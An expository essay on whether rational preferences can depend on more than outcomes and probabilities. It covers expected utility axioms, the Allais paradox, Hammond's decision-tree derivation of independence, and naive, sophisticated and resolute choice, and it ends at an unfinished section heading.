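# Whether preferences can depend on more than consequences: consequentialism in decision theory and its exceptions

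## The standard model and what it leaves out

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options when she cannot be certain of their results. In its standard form, expected utility theory, she assigns a number to each possible outcome of an option, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and prefers the option with the highest total. Her ranking therefore depends only on the options' possible outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes, a restriction decision theorists call consequentialism. It is a thesis about rational preference, and many ordinary preferences seem to violate it. People want a fair procedure as well as a good result. They mind a loss more when they could easily have avoided it, and some would rather not hear certain news until they have to. Since the 1950s, theorists have disagreed about whether such preferences are mistakes or the theory needs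 amending, and about which part to amend if it does.

### States, acts and outcomes

The usual framework comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1954. A state is a way the world might be that lies outside the agent's control. An outcome is a description of how things turn out for her. An act is something she can do, defined formally as a function that assigns one outcome to every state.

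Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, takes the case of someone wondering whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. The boat is either seaworthy or not, and she thinks the two equally likely. Suppose a year afloat without storm damage has utility 200 for her, a year afloat with storm damage has utility 20, and staying at home has utility 100 whatever the state of the boat. Then

EU(boat) = 0.5 · 200 + 0.5 · 20 = 110

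EU(home) = 0.5 · 100 + 0.5 · 100 = 100

and she should go. She should stay at home if her confidence in the boat falls below four in nine, the point at which the two totals are equal.

When the agent already knows the probabilities, the states can drop out of the description. What remains is a lottery, a list of outcomes with their probabilities, written L = {x₁, p₁; …; xₙ, pₙ}. The year on the boat becomes {no damage, 0.5; damage, 0.5}. The expected utility of a lottery is

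EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

where u is the agent's utility function. For an act in Savage's sense the formula is the same, except that the weights are her own degrees of belief in the events that lead to each outcome.

Utility here need not mean pleasure or money. Some philosophers take it to measure how strongly a person desires an outcome. Others, including Savage, treat it only as a convenient way of representing her preferences. On the second view, one has to start with preferences and show that suitable numbers exist to represent them.

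### The axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied the best-known proof of this kind in 1944. They took an agent's preferences among lotteries and laid down conditions under which those preferences behave as if she were maximising expected utility. Write L₁ ≽ L₂ when she finds L₁ at least as good as L₂, L₁ ≻ L₂ when she strictly prefers it, and L₁ ∼ L₂ when she is indifferent. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) there are four axioms:

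- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries. For all L₁ and L₂, either L₁ ≽ L₂ or L₂ ≽ L₁.
- Transitivity: her comparisons line up. If L₁ ≽ L₂ and L₂ ≽ L₃, then L₁ ≽ L₃.
- Continuity: no lottery is so good or so bad that probabilities cannot offset it. If L₁ ≽ L₂ ≽ L₃, then for some probability p, L₂ ∼ {L₁, p; L₃, 1 − p}.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. For every p above 0 and up to 1, L₁ ≽ L₂ if and only if {L₁, p; L₃, 1 − p} ≽ {L₂, p; L₃, 1 − p}.

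If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, she has a utility function such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can vary as they do between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

Most of what follows depends on independence. Suppose a coin toss gives you your choice of L₁ or L₂ if it lands heads, and L₃ if it lands tails, whichever you chose. The coin can land only one way, so you never get L₃ together with L₁ or L₂, and L₃ cannot make either of them better or worse. It therefore seems that L₃ should not affect your choice.

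Savage wanted to derive the agent's probabilities from her preferences as well, so he could not state an axiom about mixing in known proportions. The sure-thing principle plays the same part in his system. Let f, g, h and j be acts and E an event. Then

{f on E, h elsewhere} ≽ {g on E, h elsewhere} if and only if {f on E, j elsewhere} ≽ {g on E, j elsewhere}.

If two acts have the same consequences outside E, the preference between them must depend only on their consequences inside E, whatever the shared consequences are. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, describe the two conditions as conceptually very close, differing mainly in whether the framework contains probabilities from the start.

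The French economist Maurice Allais produced the standard trouble case for both conditions in 1953. Ahmed, reviewing *Risk and Rationality*, a book by the philosopher Lara Buchak, sets it out as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of dollars:

| Act | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| A₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A₃ | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| A₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

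Most people prefer A₁ to A₂, since A₁'s prize is five times as large and the chances of winning are nearly equal. Most also prefer A₄ to A₃, since A₄ pays a million for certain. But the two pairs differ only in the last column, where both acts in a pair have the same payoff. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers A₁ to A₂ must therefore prefer A₃ to A₄.

No assignment of utilities is consistent with both preferences, because the preference for A₁ implies that 0.1·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) is greater than 0.11·u(1), and the preference for A₄ implies that it is smaller.

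### Three claims under one name

Someone who makes the Allais choices violates independence, but she may still care only about prizes and their probabilities, treating any two options with the same prizes at the same odds as equally good. This is one reason to distinguish several claims that the literature calls "consequentialism".

The first claim, that an agent ranks options by their outcome lotteries, is the thesis defined at the outset. It is weaker than expected utility theory. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* makes a similar distinction for games, between a version of consequentialism stated purely in terms of preferences and one that also assumes a utility function on consequences. It gives a counterexample in which a player satisfies only the version stated in terms of preferences.

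The second and third claims concern decision trees. A decision tree shows choice points and chance events in the order they occur, ending in outcomes. A plan picks one branch at every choice point. Separability requires that a choice within a tree depend only on what can still happen from that point on. An agent who satisfies it makes the same choice whenever she faces the same remaining tree, whatever larger tree it once belonged to. Bradley and Stefánsson call this requirement "consequentialism", as does Etchart-Vincent (2002) in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*. Some authors also use "separability" for independence and the sure-thing principle. This double use underlies a remark by the economist Mark Machina, quoted in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), that forward-looking choice is a dynamic version of the condition that critics of expected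 utility reject.

Reduction is the claim that the layout of the tree does not matter. An agent who accepts it is indifferent between a lottery resolved in several stages and the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities, which she calculates by multiplying along the branches. Theorists often adopt reduction with little argument. All the papers on dynamic choice that *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* reviews assume it.

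A game with two coin tosses shows that the three claims are separate. Ruth wins £100 if a fair coin lands heads twice in a row, and nothing otherwise. If the first toss lands heads, she may take £45 instead of going on to the second. Suppose Ruth dislikes risk, so that when a gamble resolves in a single step, she values a half chance of a prize at two fifths of the prize and a quarter chance at one fifth. She satisfies the first claim for single-step gambles, because she considers only prizes and probabilities. But she prefers £45 for certain to a half chance of £100 (worth £40 to her), and she prefers a quarter chance of £100 (worth £20) to a half chance of £45 (worth £18). Each option in the second pair is a half chance of getting an option from the first pair and a half chance of getting nothing, so she violates independence.

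At the start of the game, if she accepts reduction, she treats the plan of going on as a quarter chance of £100 and the plan of stopping as a half chance of £45, so she plans to go on. If the first toss lands heads and she also accepts separability, she now compares only a certain £45 with a half chance of £100, and she takes the £45, which contradicts her plan.

Ruth can avoid the contradiction by giving up separability and keeping reduction. She then goes on to the second toss, because she has already run the risk of the first and going on was the better plan when she weighed the two tosses together. If someone had offered her the same choice without a first toss, she would have taken the money. Machina defends a view of this type, in which later preferences depend on risks the agent has already borne. *Dynamic decision making without expected utility* also keeps reduction, for a family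 of rules that includes Ruth's, and restores consistency by letting a choice inside the decision tree depend on more than what can still happen.

Or she can give up reduction and keep separability. She starts at the end of the tree. The second toss is worth £40 to her, so after a first head she would stop and take the £45. Seen from the start, going on is a half chance of something worth £40, which she values at £16, while stopping is a half chance of £45, which she values at £18. She therefore plans to stop, and does so if the coin lands heads. As a result, she values a quarter chance of £100 at £20 in one draw but at £16 in two tosses. Etchart-Vincent traces this approach to work by Uzi Segal in the early 1990s and thinks it original and normatively sound, but says it makes probabilities in decision trees awkward to calculate with.

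The first claim can fail while the other two hold. A gambler who prefers tossing the coin herself to having the croupier toss it at the same odds does not rank options by prizes and probabilities alone. She may still multiply probabilities along the branches and consider only what lies ahead at each choice.

The shared name is partly justified, because someone who applies the first claim to whole plans, and counts only their final probabilities, has already accepted reduction. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* goes further and derives separability, reduction and dynamic consistency (carrying out the plan judged best at the start) from a single consequentialist hypothesis about behaviour in decision trees. The economist Peter Hammond had used a hypothesis of this kind in 1988 to argue for independence.

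Under reduction, only final probabilities matter, so it also makes no difference whether Ruth's second toss follows at once or a week later, so long as the prize arrives on the same day. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) point out that standard models of dynamic choice cannot combine three properties often thought desirable: this indifference to timing, consistency over time, and the ability to treat attitudes to time and to risk separately.

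All three claims differ from moral consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on the goodness of its results. Thoma stresses that expected utility theory prescribes no ends. A miser who cares only about the size of his fortune can satisfy every axiom. Many moral consequentialists use the theory's formula and hold that people ought to maximise expected moral goodness, but the requirement to maximise goodness in particular comes from their ethics. They could also hold the same ethics without the formula, for example by giving extra weight to an act's worst possible results.

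### What an inventory of goods omits

The definition of an outcome as "how things turn out for the agent" does not specify how much the description should include. Savage meant it to cover everything that might happen to the person, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia most contemporary authors include any fact about her situation that matters to her. Applied work usually describes outcomes more narrowly. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* observes that social scientists generally attach utility to material goods, so that an outcome records only who owns what. They do so because this restriction, together with the assumption that each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the last, lets them derive regularities such as the law of demand.

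At least five kinds of concern have no place in such a record:

- Process: a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin for it than simply hand it to either child.
- Unrealised alternatives: a man who turned down a certain million and won nothing minds the nothing more than a man who never had the offer.
- Timing: a couple who will have the same baby in either case do not want to learn its sex before the birth.
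- Feelings: the holder of a losing lottery ticket enjoyed the week in which she could still hope.
- Other people's beliefs: a diner leaves a tip because the waiter expects one, and would happily keep the money if the waiter expected nothing.

Machina's example of the mother shows that no choice of utilities can make the narrow model fit her preferences. Let a be the utility of the daughter's getting the treat and b the utility of the son's getting it. The coin toss then has expected utility ½a + ½b. The mother prefers the toss to giving the treat directly to either child, so ½a + ½b would have to exceed both a and b, but the average of two numbers cannot exceed both of them.

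### Changing the rule or enriching the outcomes

Theorists who do not want to call such preferences irrational have two ways to accommodate them. They can replace the rule that turns utilities and probabilities into a ranking, or they can keep the rule and include the missing concern in the description of the outcome. To compare these approaches on Allais's tickets, set u(0) = 0, u(1) = 10 and u(5) = 13, with prizes in millions. Expected utility is then higher for A₁ than for A₂ (1.3 to 1.1), in line with most people's preference, but it is also higher for A₃ than for A₄ (10.2 to 10), contrary to most people's preference.

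Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility changes the rule. The agent begins with the utility of the worst outcome, which she is sure to get at least. She then adds each successive improvement, weighted not by the probability p of doing at least that well but by r(p), where r is a function expressing her attitude to risk. With outcomes ordered from worst to best,

REU(L) = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)·(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(pₙ)·(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)).

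If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Ahmed illustrates the difference with r(p) = p² and an even bet to win or lose a dollar, taking utility to be equal to money. The bet is worth −1 + 0.25 · 2 = −0.5, so the agent would pay up to fifty cents to avoid it, even though each cent matters to her as much as the last. Ruth follows the same rule with r(½) = 0.4 and r(¼) = 0.2. On the Allais tickets, with r(p) = p² and the utilities above, the rule gives both of the common preferences, since A₁ is worth 0.130 and A₂ 0.121, while A₄ is worth 10 and A₃ about 9.83.

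We can instead enrich the outcomes. A person who draws ticket 1 under A₃ gets nothing and also has reason for regret, because she could have had a million for certain. If we call her outcome "nothing, with regret" and give it a utility of −30, the expected utility of A₃ falls to 8.9 + 1.3 − 0.3 = 9.9, below the 10 of A₄, and the other three totals don't change. This again gives the common preferences, this time under the old rule.

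Some economists compromise by keeping utility for goods and adding one term to the rule, such as a term for anticipated regret or for riskiness. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* objects that this does not generalise well, since people care about many things besides goods and each would need its own term. The textbook also describes a case that regret could not explain. Suppose the draw takes place after the chooser's death, the money goes to her children, and they never learn how they came by it. Nobody is left to feel regret, yet she might still want the certain million for them. An enriched description can cover this case too if it records that she ran a risk she could have avoided, but what it then adds to the outcome is a fact about the choice she faced, not a feeling. How finely one may divide outcomes in this way, and on what principle, is disputed.

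The two responses disagree on a substantive question, which *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) puts as whether a person's attitudes to uncertain prospects help to define her ends in their own right, or whether prospects matter to her only for the outcomes they may lead to. The answer also affects what the Allais choices show. If Buchak is right, they are a counterexample to independence, and a rational agent may violate the axiom. If regret belongs in the outcome, the choices do not violate the axiom, because drawing ticket 1 under A₁ leads to a different outcome from drawing it under A₃, so the two pairs of acts no longer share the structure to which independence applies.

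## The argument from decision trees: why only consequences should count

Some people find independence obvious and others think it wrong, so stating it as an axiom does not settle the matter. In 1988 Peter Hammond tried to derive it from three premises about how an agent behaves in decision trees. He proved that anyone who satisfies the premises must also satisfy independence. A person who accepts the proof but makes Allais's choices has to explain which premise she rejects.

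### The premises

Hammond's trees are finite. They contain choice points, chance events with known probabilities above zero, and tips, each with an outcome attached. A behaviour rule β lists the moves an agent finds acceptable at each choice point n of each tree T. Write T(n) for the part of the tree from n onwards, taken as a tree in its own right. Let F(T) be the set of lotteries she could bring about in T by one plan or another, and Φ(T) the set she may end up with if she follows β. In a later paper, Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, states the premises in roughly this form:

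- Unrestricted domain: β covers every finite tree with outcomes from a given set, and names at least one acceptable move at every choice point.
- Separability: β(T, n) = β(T(n), n). At n she does what she would do if the tree had started there.
- Invariance: Φ(T) = C(F(T)), where C is a single function that picks the acceptable lotteries from any available set. If two trees make the same lotteries available, she ends up with the same ones in both, whatever their shapes.

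(Hammond himself calls separability "dynamic consistency" and invariance "consequentialist choice".)

One finds F(T) by working back from the tips of the tree. At a tip, only the outcome there is available. At a choice point, every lottery available on any branch is available. At a chance event, one takes an available lottery from each branch and mixes them in proportion to the branches' probabilities. One finds Φ(T) the same way, except that only the acceptable branches count at a choice point. Because the chance step multiplies probabilities along the branches, the definition of what is available already includes reduction.

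### Deriving independence

Say that an agent weakly prefers lottery p to lottery q if p is acceptable to her when they are her only options. Suppose she strictly prefers p, meaning that she accepts only p. Take any third lottery r and any probability α between 0 and 1. In tree T, she faces a choice between p and q with probability α, and otherwise gets r.

1. The choice point inside T, taken alone, is a straight choice between p and q. By separability she takes p there, as she would if nothing had come before.
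2. Following β in T therefore gives her p with probability α and r otherwise, so Φ(T) = {αp + (1 − α)r}.
3. Two lotteries were available to her in T: αp + (1 − α)r and αq + (1 − α)r. Let T′ be a tree that offers a straight choice between these two. The unrestricted domain guarantees that β covers it.
4. Since F(T′) = F(T), invariance gives Φ(T′) = Φ(T). She takes αp + (1 − α)r in the straight choice too.

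If she had been indifferent between p and q, both moves would have been acceptable in T, and so both mixtures would have been acceptable in T′. If she had preferred q, the same steps would have led to the mixture containing q. So

p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r,

which is independence.

The argument works only if α is above zero. If α = 0, both mixtures are just r. Since r is always at least as good as itself, the condition would then make any lottery p at least as good as any other lottery q, so all lotteries would be equally good. Hammond therefore excludes branches of zero probability from the domain.

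The premises also rule out cyclical preferences. Suppose an agent prefers p to q, q to r, and r to p, and that p is acceptable to her when all three are available. By invariance, p must also be acceptable in a tree where she first either takes q or goes on to a choice between p and r. But by separability she would take r at that second choice, so p cannot be acceptable. Similar trees rule out q and r, so none of the three options is acceptable, which contradicts the first premise. Hammond extends this reasoning to show that her preferences must be fully transitive.

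Completeness follows almost immediately, because β has to accept at least one option from every pair. In a comment on Grilo's forum post *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni objects that this shows only that we can represent the agent's behaviour by complete preferences, not that she should have such preferences when she deliberates. An agent who picks arbitrarily between two options she cannot compare behaves, in that one choice, like an agent who is indifferent between them.

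Someone may be unable to compare a week in Rome with a week in Tokyo, even when $50 is added to the Rome trip. In one decision tree, she can take Rome with $50 now or choose later between plain Rome and Tokyo. She may well wait to keep Tokyo available and then pick plain Rome. In another tree, she can take Tokyo now or choose later between Rome with and without the $50, and she will never end up with plain Rome. Both trees offer the same three holidays, so she violates invariance. Hammond's premises therefore exclude at least this familiar kind of incomparability, though someone who thinks it reasonable could take that as a reason to doubt the premises.

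### From an ordering to expected utility

An ordering that satisfies independence may not be representable by a utility function. Suppose an agent compares gambles by their chance of death, and considers their chance of a prize only if the chances of death are equal. She satisfies all three premises, but no utility function represents her preferences, because no increase in the chance of the prize makes up for even the smallest increase in the chance of death. To exclude such preferences, Hammond adds a continuity condition, which requires acceptable behaviour to vary continuously with the probabilities in the tree. An agent who also meets this condition maximises expected utility.

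So far the tree has supplied the probabilities. To derive them instead, Hammond adds points at which the agent learns something about the state of the world, such as which horse has won a race, and the tree gives no probability for what she learns. Hammond recounts in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* that the premises then also imply a version of the sure-thing principle. Two more assumptions yield subjective probabilities that obey Bayes' rule: the agent values an outcome equally in whatever state it occurs, and she does not care whether a lottery with known odds takes place before or after the race. These probabilities are all above zero, so she cannot treat any state in the model as certain not to occur.

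Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, recasts the argument in terms of regret. He begins with Savage, who found that his own answers to Allais's problem violated independence and decided he had made a mistake. Savage compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to order it with a radio, for a total of $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. The man then realises he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. Hammond calls the result of such an error predictably regrettable. The term covers neither bad luck after a sensible gamble nor the feeling of regret, which he would count as part of an outcome.

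The new version starts with the agent's preferences between pairs of lotteries, given each event that she might learn has occurred. For any set F of available lotteries, let R(F) be the regrettable ones, which can never be the whole set. Her preferences are prerational if there is some behaviour rule, covering all finite trees, under which

Φ(T(n)) = F(T(n)) minus R(F(T(n)))

at every point n of every tree. In other words, from wherever she stands she may end up with any available lottery that is not regrettable, and with no other. Hammond proves that preferences are prerational exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and the sure-thing principle. With continuity and an assumption that she values outcomes alike across states, this again gives subjective expected utility, even where different outcomes are possible in different states, as they are when one state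 is a fatal accident.

According to Grilo, Hammond regards this paper as an advance on his 1988 paper. Its starting assumptions are weaker, since Hammond no longer assumes that the agent behaves rationally, only that some rule would fit her preferences. He also lets her revise her plans as often as she likes, and defines her behaviour by the first move of whatever plan she has at the time. But R depends only on the lotteries still available at n, and the equation has to hold at every n. The definition of prerationality therefore now includes separability and invariance, and a critic who rejected either in 1988 has the same reason to reject the definition.

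### A change of plan

A simpler relative of Allais's problem illustrates a violation of independence. Many people would rather have $3,000 for certain than an 80% chance of $4,000, but would rather have a 20% chance of $4,000 than a 25% chance of $3,000. If u(0) = 0, the first preference requires u(3,000) > 0.8·u(4,000). The second requires 0.2·u(4,000) > 0.25·u(3,000), and multiplying by four gives 0.8·u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first.

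Suppose Ruth, the player in the coin game, has these preferences. She already values a 25% chance of a prize at a fifth of the prize. Let her also value an 80% chance at 70% of the prize and a 20% chance at 17%. She then prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, which is worth $2,800 to her. But she prefers a 20% chance of $4,000, worth $680 to her, to a 25% chance of $3,000, worth $600.

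The first pair of options can be put in a tree where Ruth has a 75% chance of getting nothing and a 25% chance of getting to choose between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. At the start, planning to gamble gives her a 20% chance (0.25 × 0.8) of $4,000, and planning to take the money gives her a 25% chance of $3,000. So, as in the coin game, she plans to gamble, but if she reaches the choice she takes the $3,000.

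Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put all three problems to respondents in *Prospect Theory* (1979), with prizes in Israeli pounds. They used anonymous questionnaires, varied the order of the problems, and told respondents there were no correct answers.

| Problem | Chose the chance of 4,000 | Chose 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4,000, or 3,000 for certain | 20% | 80% |
| 20% chance of 4,000, or 25% chance of 3,000 | 65% | 35% |
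| 25% chance of reaching the first problem | 22% | 78% |

In the two-stage problem, respondents had to choose before the game began. If they had calculated as Ruth does, most would have chosen the gamble, since the final probabilities are those of the second problem. Instead they answered almost exactly as people answered the first problem, apparently ignoring the stage that the two options had in common. The choices were hypothetical, and a different group answered the two-stage problem, so we cannot tell from the figures how many individuals would have switched. But the results suggest that most people with Allais-type preferences would not change their plan halfway through a tree, because they do not accept reduction. *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger 2010) starts from related experimental evidence that people are more averse to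 risk when it resolves gradually.

### What the violator pays

Someone who calculates like Ruth can lose money. Suppose first that she is naive, meaning she does not foresee her change of mind. She holds a ticket with a 25% chance of $3,000. She gladly pays $50 to exchange it for one that gives, with the same 25% probability, an 80% chance of $4,000. If the 25% chance comes up, she gladly pays another $100 to exchange the 80% chance for a certain $3,000. She now has what her original ticket would have given her, less $150. If the 25% chance does not come up, she has lost $50.

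A sophisticated Ruth predicts her later choice and refuses to pay for a gamble that she would trade away. But in the original tree she knows that she will take the $3,000, so the tree is worth $600 to her, whereas the plan of gambling would be worth $680. She would pay up to $80 at the start for a device that forced her to gamble, though she could carry out the same plan for free if she were willing to follow it when the time came. Hammond drew this distinction between naive and sophisticated agents in 1976. In the abstract, which appears in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, he says that both kinds are likely to be incoherent when tastes change, meaning that no preference relation matches their choices.

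Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, describes another drawback. Ruth must choose between two tickets that are worthless unless a card, already drawn and laid face down, is a heart. If it is, one ticket pays $3,000 and the other gives an 80% chance of $4,000. She may look at the card for free before choosing. If she looks and sees a heart, she will pick the $3,000 ticket, and if she sees anything else, her choice makes no difference. Looking therefore gives her a 25% chance of $3,000, which is worth $600 to her. If she doesn't look, she picks the other ticket, which is worth $680 to her, so she would pay up to $80 to keep the card face down.

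Wakker shows that this generalises. It was well known that an expected utility maximiser never declines free information. He proves the converse, that an agent who never declines free information must satisfy independence, given that her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. He assumes that Ruth foresees her later choice and has no way of binding herself, but not that she approves of the choice in advance. He thinks this matters because assuming that an agent always approves in advance of her foreseen choices is, in his view, more or less equivalent to assuming independence, so an argument that relied on it would have no force.

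The result depends on how the gambles are set up. In *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, Sobel (1989) points out that both of Wakker's options depend on the same event. If each of Ruth's tickets had its own card, looking would let her pick whichever ticket was still live. Her chance of holding a live one would rise from 1 in 4 to 7 in 16, so she would be glad to look. Sobel concludes that a violator would be averse to information in some situations, but need not be in any given one.

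David Kelsey, writing in the same commentaries, doubts that refusing information is always irrational. He imagines being offered a test for a gene that would kill him at about forty. He might decline, even if the result would change nothing he could do, because he does not want to live with the knowledge. Wakker replies that this information affects how good the agent's life is, and that such effects belong in the description of the outcomes. His argument covers only information that doesn't change utilities. But he had already admitted that this defence can look circular, since whenever someone violates independence, Wakker can say that some background condition has failed. He suggests reading the paper more as a proposal about how to set up decision problems than as a proof.

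Kelsey also notes that the card is worth nothing to an expected utility maximiser, who would choose the same ticket whether or not she looked. So Ruth gives up nothing that such an agent would have found useful. She avoids the information because it would lead her to choose a ticket that she would now rather not choose. Wakker concedes that it is somewhat trivial to observe that an agent prefers beforehand what she prefers beforehand. The $80 looks like a waste because we think Ruth could look at the card and still pick the ticket she wanted. An agent who sticks to her earlier plan, as defenders of resolute choice recommend, does exactly that and pays nothing. The people who pay are therefore those who violate independence and also choose afresh at every point.

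Irving LaValle adds a practical difficulty. Analysts usually cut a decision tree off at a convenient point and write in a value for everything beyond it. For someone who violates independence, this can change the ranking of the first moves, so in principle she would have to draw a tree that included everything in the future that matters to her.

### Which premise does the work

The philosopher Edward McClennen divides the argument more finely than Hammond does. In *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), a chapter of his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, he traces Hammond's framework to four conditions. In Ruth's case they connect as follows:

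- SEP, which is separability, says that if she prefers $3,000 in a straight choice she will also take it inside the tree.
- DC, dynamic consistency, says that what she does inside the tree is what she planned at the start.
- NEC says that the plan she adopts in the tree is the one she would pick if she had to commit herself to a complete plan at the start.
- SR says that she ranks such commitments by the lotteries they lead to.

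Together these conditions imply that if Ruth prefers the certain $3,000, she must prefer a 25% chance of $3,000 to a 20% chance of $4,000. She does not, so she must violate at least one of them. If she is naive, she plans to gamble and then takes the money, which violates DC. If she is sophisticated, she plans to take the money but would commit herself to the gamble if she could, which violates NEC. If she is resolute, she gambles inside the tree although she would take the $3,000 in a straight choice, which violates SEP. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents seem to violate SR, since they had to commit themselves to a choice before the first stage and still did not base it on the final probabilities.

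McClennen finds both SR and NEC in Hammond's invariance premise. Hammond's system has no separate DC condition, since it describes what an agent does rather than what she plans. But invariance has the same effect, because it requires her conduct in the tree to match the choice she would make between the two lotteries at the start. Hammond observes that even a naive agent satisfies separability, but that her behaviour nearly always violates invariance. Three of the four types of agent therefore reject invariance, while the resolute agent keeps it and has to give up separability.

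This also shows that invariance alone does not assume what Hammond set out to prove, since the resolute Ruth satisfies it and still violates independence. Separability alone doesn't either, since the sophisticated Ruth satisfies it and violates independence too. The argument needs both conditions to derive independence, so the question is whether someone who has not already accepted independence has reason to accept both.

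Hammond's stated reason is that hardly anyone questions the idea that acts are valued by their consequences. In the opening of his 1988 paper, which the philosopher Isaac Levi quotes, Hammond supports this by citing Savage's definition of an act. But Ruth can accept that definition, since in a single choice she looks only at prizes and their probabilities. Invariance also requires the choices she makes after part of the risk has passed to agree with choices made beforehand. This doesn't follow from the definition of an act, so Hammond needs a separate argument for it. The obvious one appeals to the losses described above, but an agent can avoid those losses without satisfying independence, by being resolute. They therefore give her a reason to satisfy independence only if she already accepts separability.

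How much invariance demands also depends on what counts as an outcome. Hammond presumes that outcomes include everything relevant to the agent's behaviour. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* gives the example of a player whose preferences depend on whether Barbara would have shouted at him in a situation that never arose. He violates that paper's version of consequentialism if outcomes record only what people actually did, but satisfies it if they also record what Barbara would have done. Someone who makes the Allais choices can try to avoid conflict with invariance in the same way, by distinguishing plain nothing from nothing after turning down a certain $3,000. This removes the conflict but causes a problem with the unrestricted domain, which allows any outcome at the tip of any tree, and so allows "nothing after turning down a certain $3,000" in trees where nobody offered her $3,000.

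Hammond came to claim less for the argument than its form suggests. In his paper on normal form games, he writes that such arguments "do not really justify Bayesian rationality". He thinks they show that critics of expected utility must go beyond one-shot choices like Allais's and explain how an agent with their preferences should act when she makes several decisions in sequence.

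## Letting the past of a decision count

Separability requires an agent to choose as though the decision tree began where she now stands. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) argued that someone who violates independence has no reason to obey separability. Such a person values a lottery as a whole, so the worth of one branch to her depends on the others. If she ignored the branches that did not occur and judged the rest as a new tree, she would be assuming that the worth of a branch does not depend on the others, which is false of her preferences.

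### Keeping the whole lottery in view

Ruth's tree gives her a 75% chance of nothing and a 25% chance of choosing between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. When she faces that choice without the earlier gamble, she takes the $3,000.

Let V be the function by which Ruth values complete lotteries. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, sets out how Machina's rule uses it. When Ruth reaches the choice, she puts each remaining option back into the original lottery and holds the branch that did not come up fixed, at its original probability. She therefore compares

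V(0, 0.75; 3,000, 0.25) = 600

V(0, 0.75; 4,000, 0.20; 0, 0.05) = 680

and gambles, as she planned. The rule keeps plans in place in other trees too. At the start, an agent picks the plan whose complete lottery has the highest V. By the time she reaches a later choice, some complete lotteries have dropped out of reach, but the one she picked has not, and it still has the highest V of those that remain.

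An expected utility maximiser could follow the same rule, but it would not change her choice. Both her totals would contain 0.75·u(0), which cancels. Dividing what is left by 0.25 gives the comparison she would make if the tree began at the choice, so she can forget the first stage. Ruth's totals do not split up in this way.

Machina defends the rule by arguing that a person with such preferences experiences a risk she has run as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", and that this does not make the risk irrelevant. Some of his examples concern appetite. How much someone wants another slice of pizza depends on how many she has eaten, and nobody thinks she should decide as if she had eaten none.

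His best-known example continues the story of the mother who would rather toss a coin for a treat than hand it to either of her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin reminds his mother that she preferred a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She replies that he has had his chance.

Machina's rule supports her. If she gives Abigail the treat now, she completes a lottery in which each child had a chance of ½. If she tosses again after heads but would not have done so after tails, Benjamin's overall chance is ½ + ½ · ½ = ¾ and Abigail's is ¼, the kind of inequality she tossed the coin to avoid. A mother who looked only ahead would have to grant Benjamin's request, then the next loser's, and so on, and would never hand over the treat.

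### Three ways through the tree

Machina's rule is one of several ways for someone like Ruth to handle a decision tree. The distinction between naive and sophisticated agents goes back to the economist Robert Strotz, who in 1956 studied consumers whose tastes change over time. McClennen later added the resolute agent, who sticks to the plan that looked best at the start.

In this tree, a naive Ruth and a sophisticated Ruth both take the $3,000, so we could not tell them apart by what they do. McClennen separates them by adding another option at the start. In Ruth's case, suppose she may decline to enter the tree and instead accept a ticket that depends on the same first draw but pays a dollar more either way: $3,001 with a probability of 25%, and $1 otherwise. She values this ticket at 1 + 0.2 · 3,000 = $601.

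| Ruth is | At the start | If the 25% chance comes up | Lottery she ends up with | Worth to her at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Enters, planning to gamble | Takes the $3,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 | $600 |
| Sophisticated | Accepts the ticket | Collects $3,001 | 25% chance of $3,001, otherwise $1 | $601 |
| Resolute | Enters, planning to gamble | Gambles | 20% chance of $4,000 | $680 |

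The naive Ruth ends up with a dollar less than the ticket would have given her, whatever the result of the draw. The sophisticated Ruth avoids this loss by foreseeing her later choice, but only the resolute Ruth gets the lottery that all three liked best.

An agent who follows Machina's rule makes the same choices as a resolute agent, and Lotito treats the two models as substantially equivalent. Etchart-Vincent points out a psychological difference. When Machina's agent reaches the choice, she prefers the gamble, given the risk she has already run, so she needs no willpower. McClennen's agent has to hold herself to a choice she would otherwise not make, and McClennen has to explain why she should.

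### Why stick to a plan?

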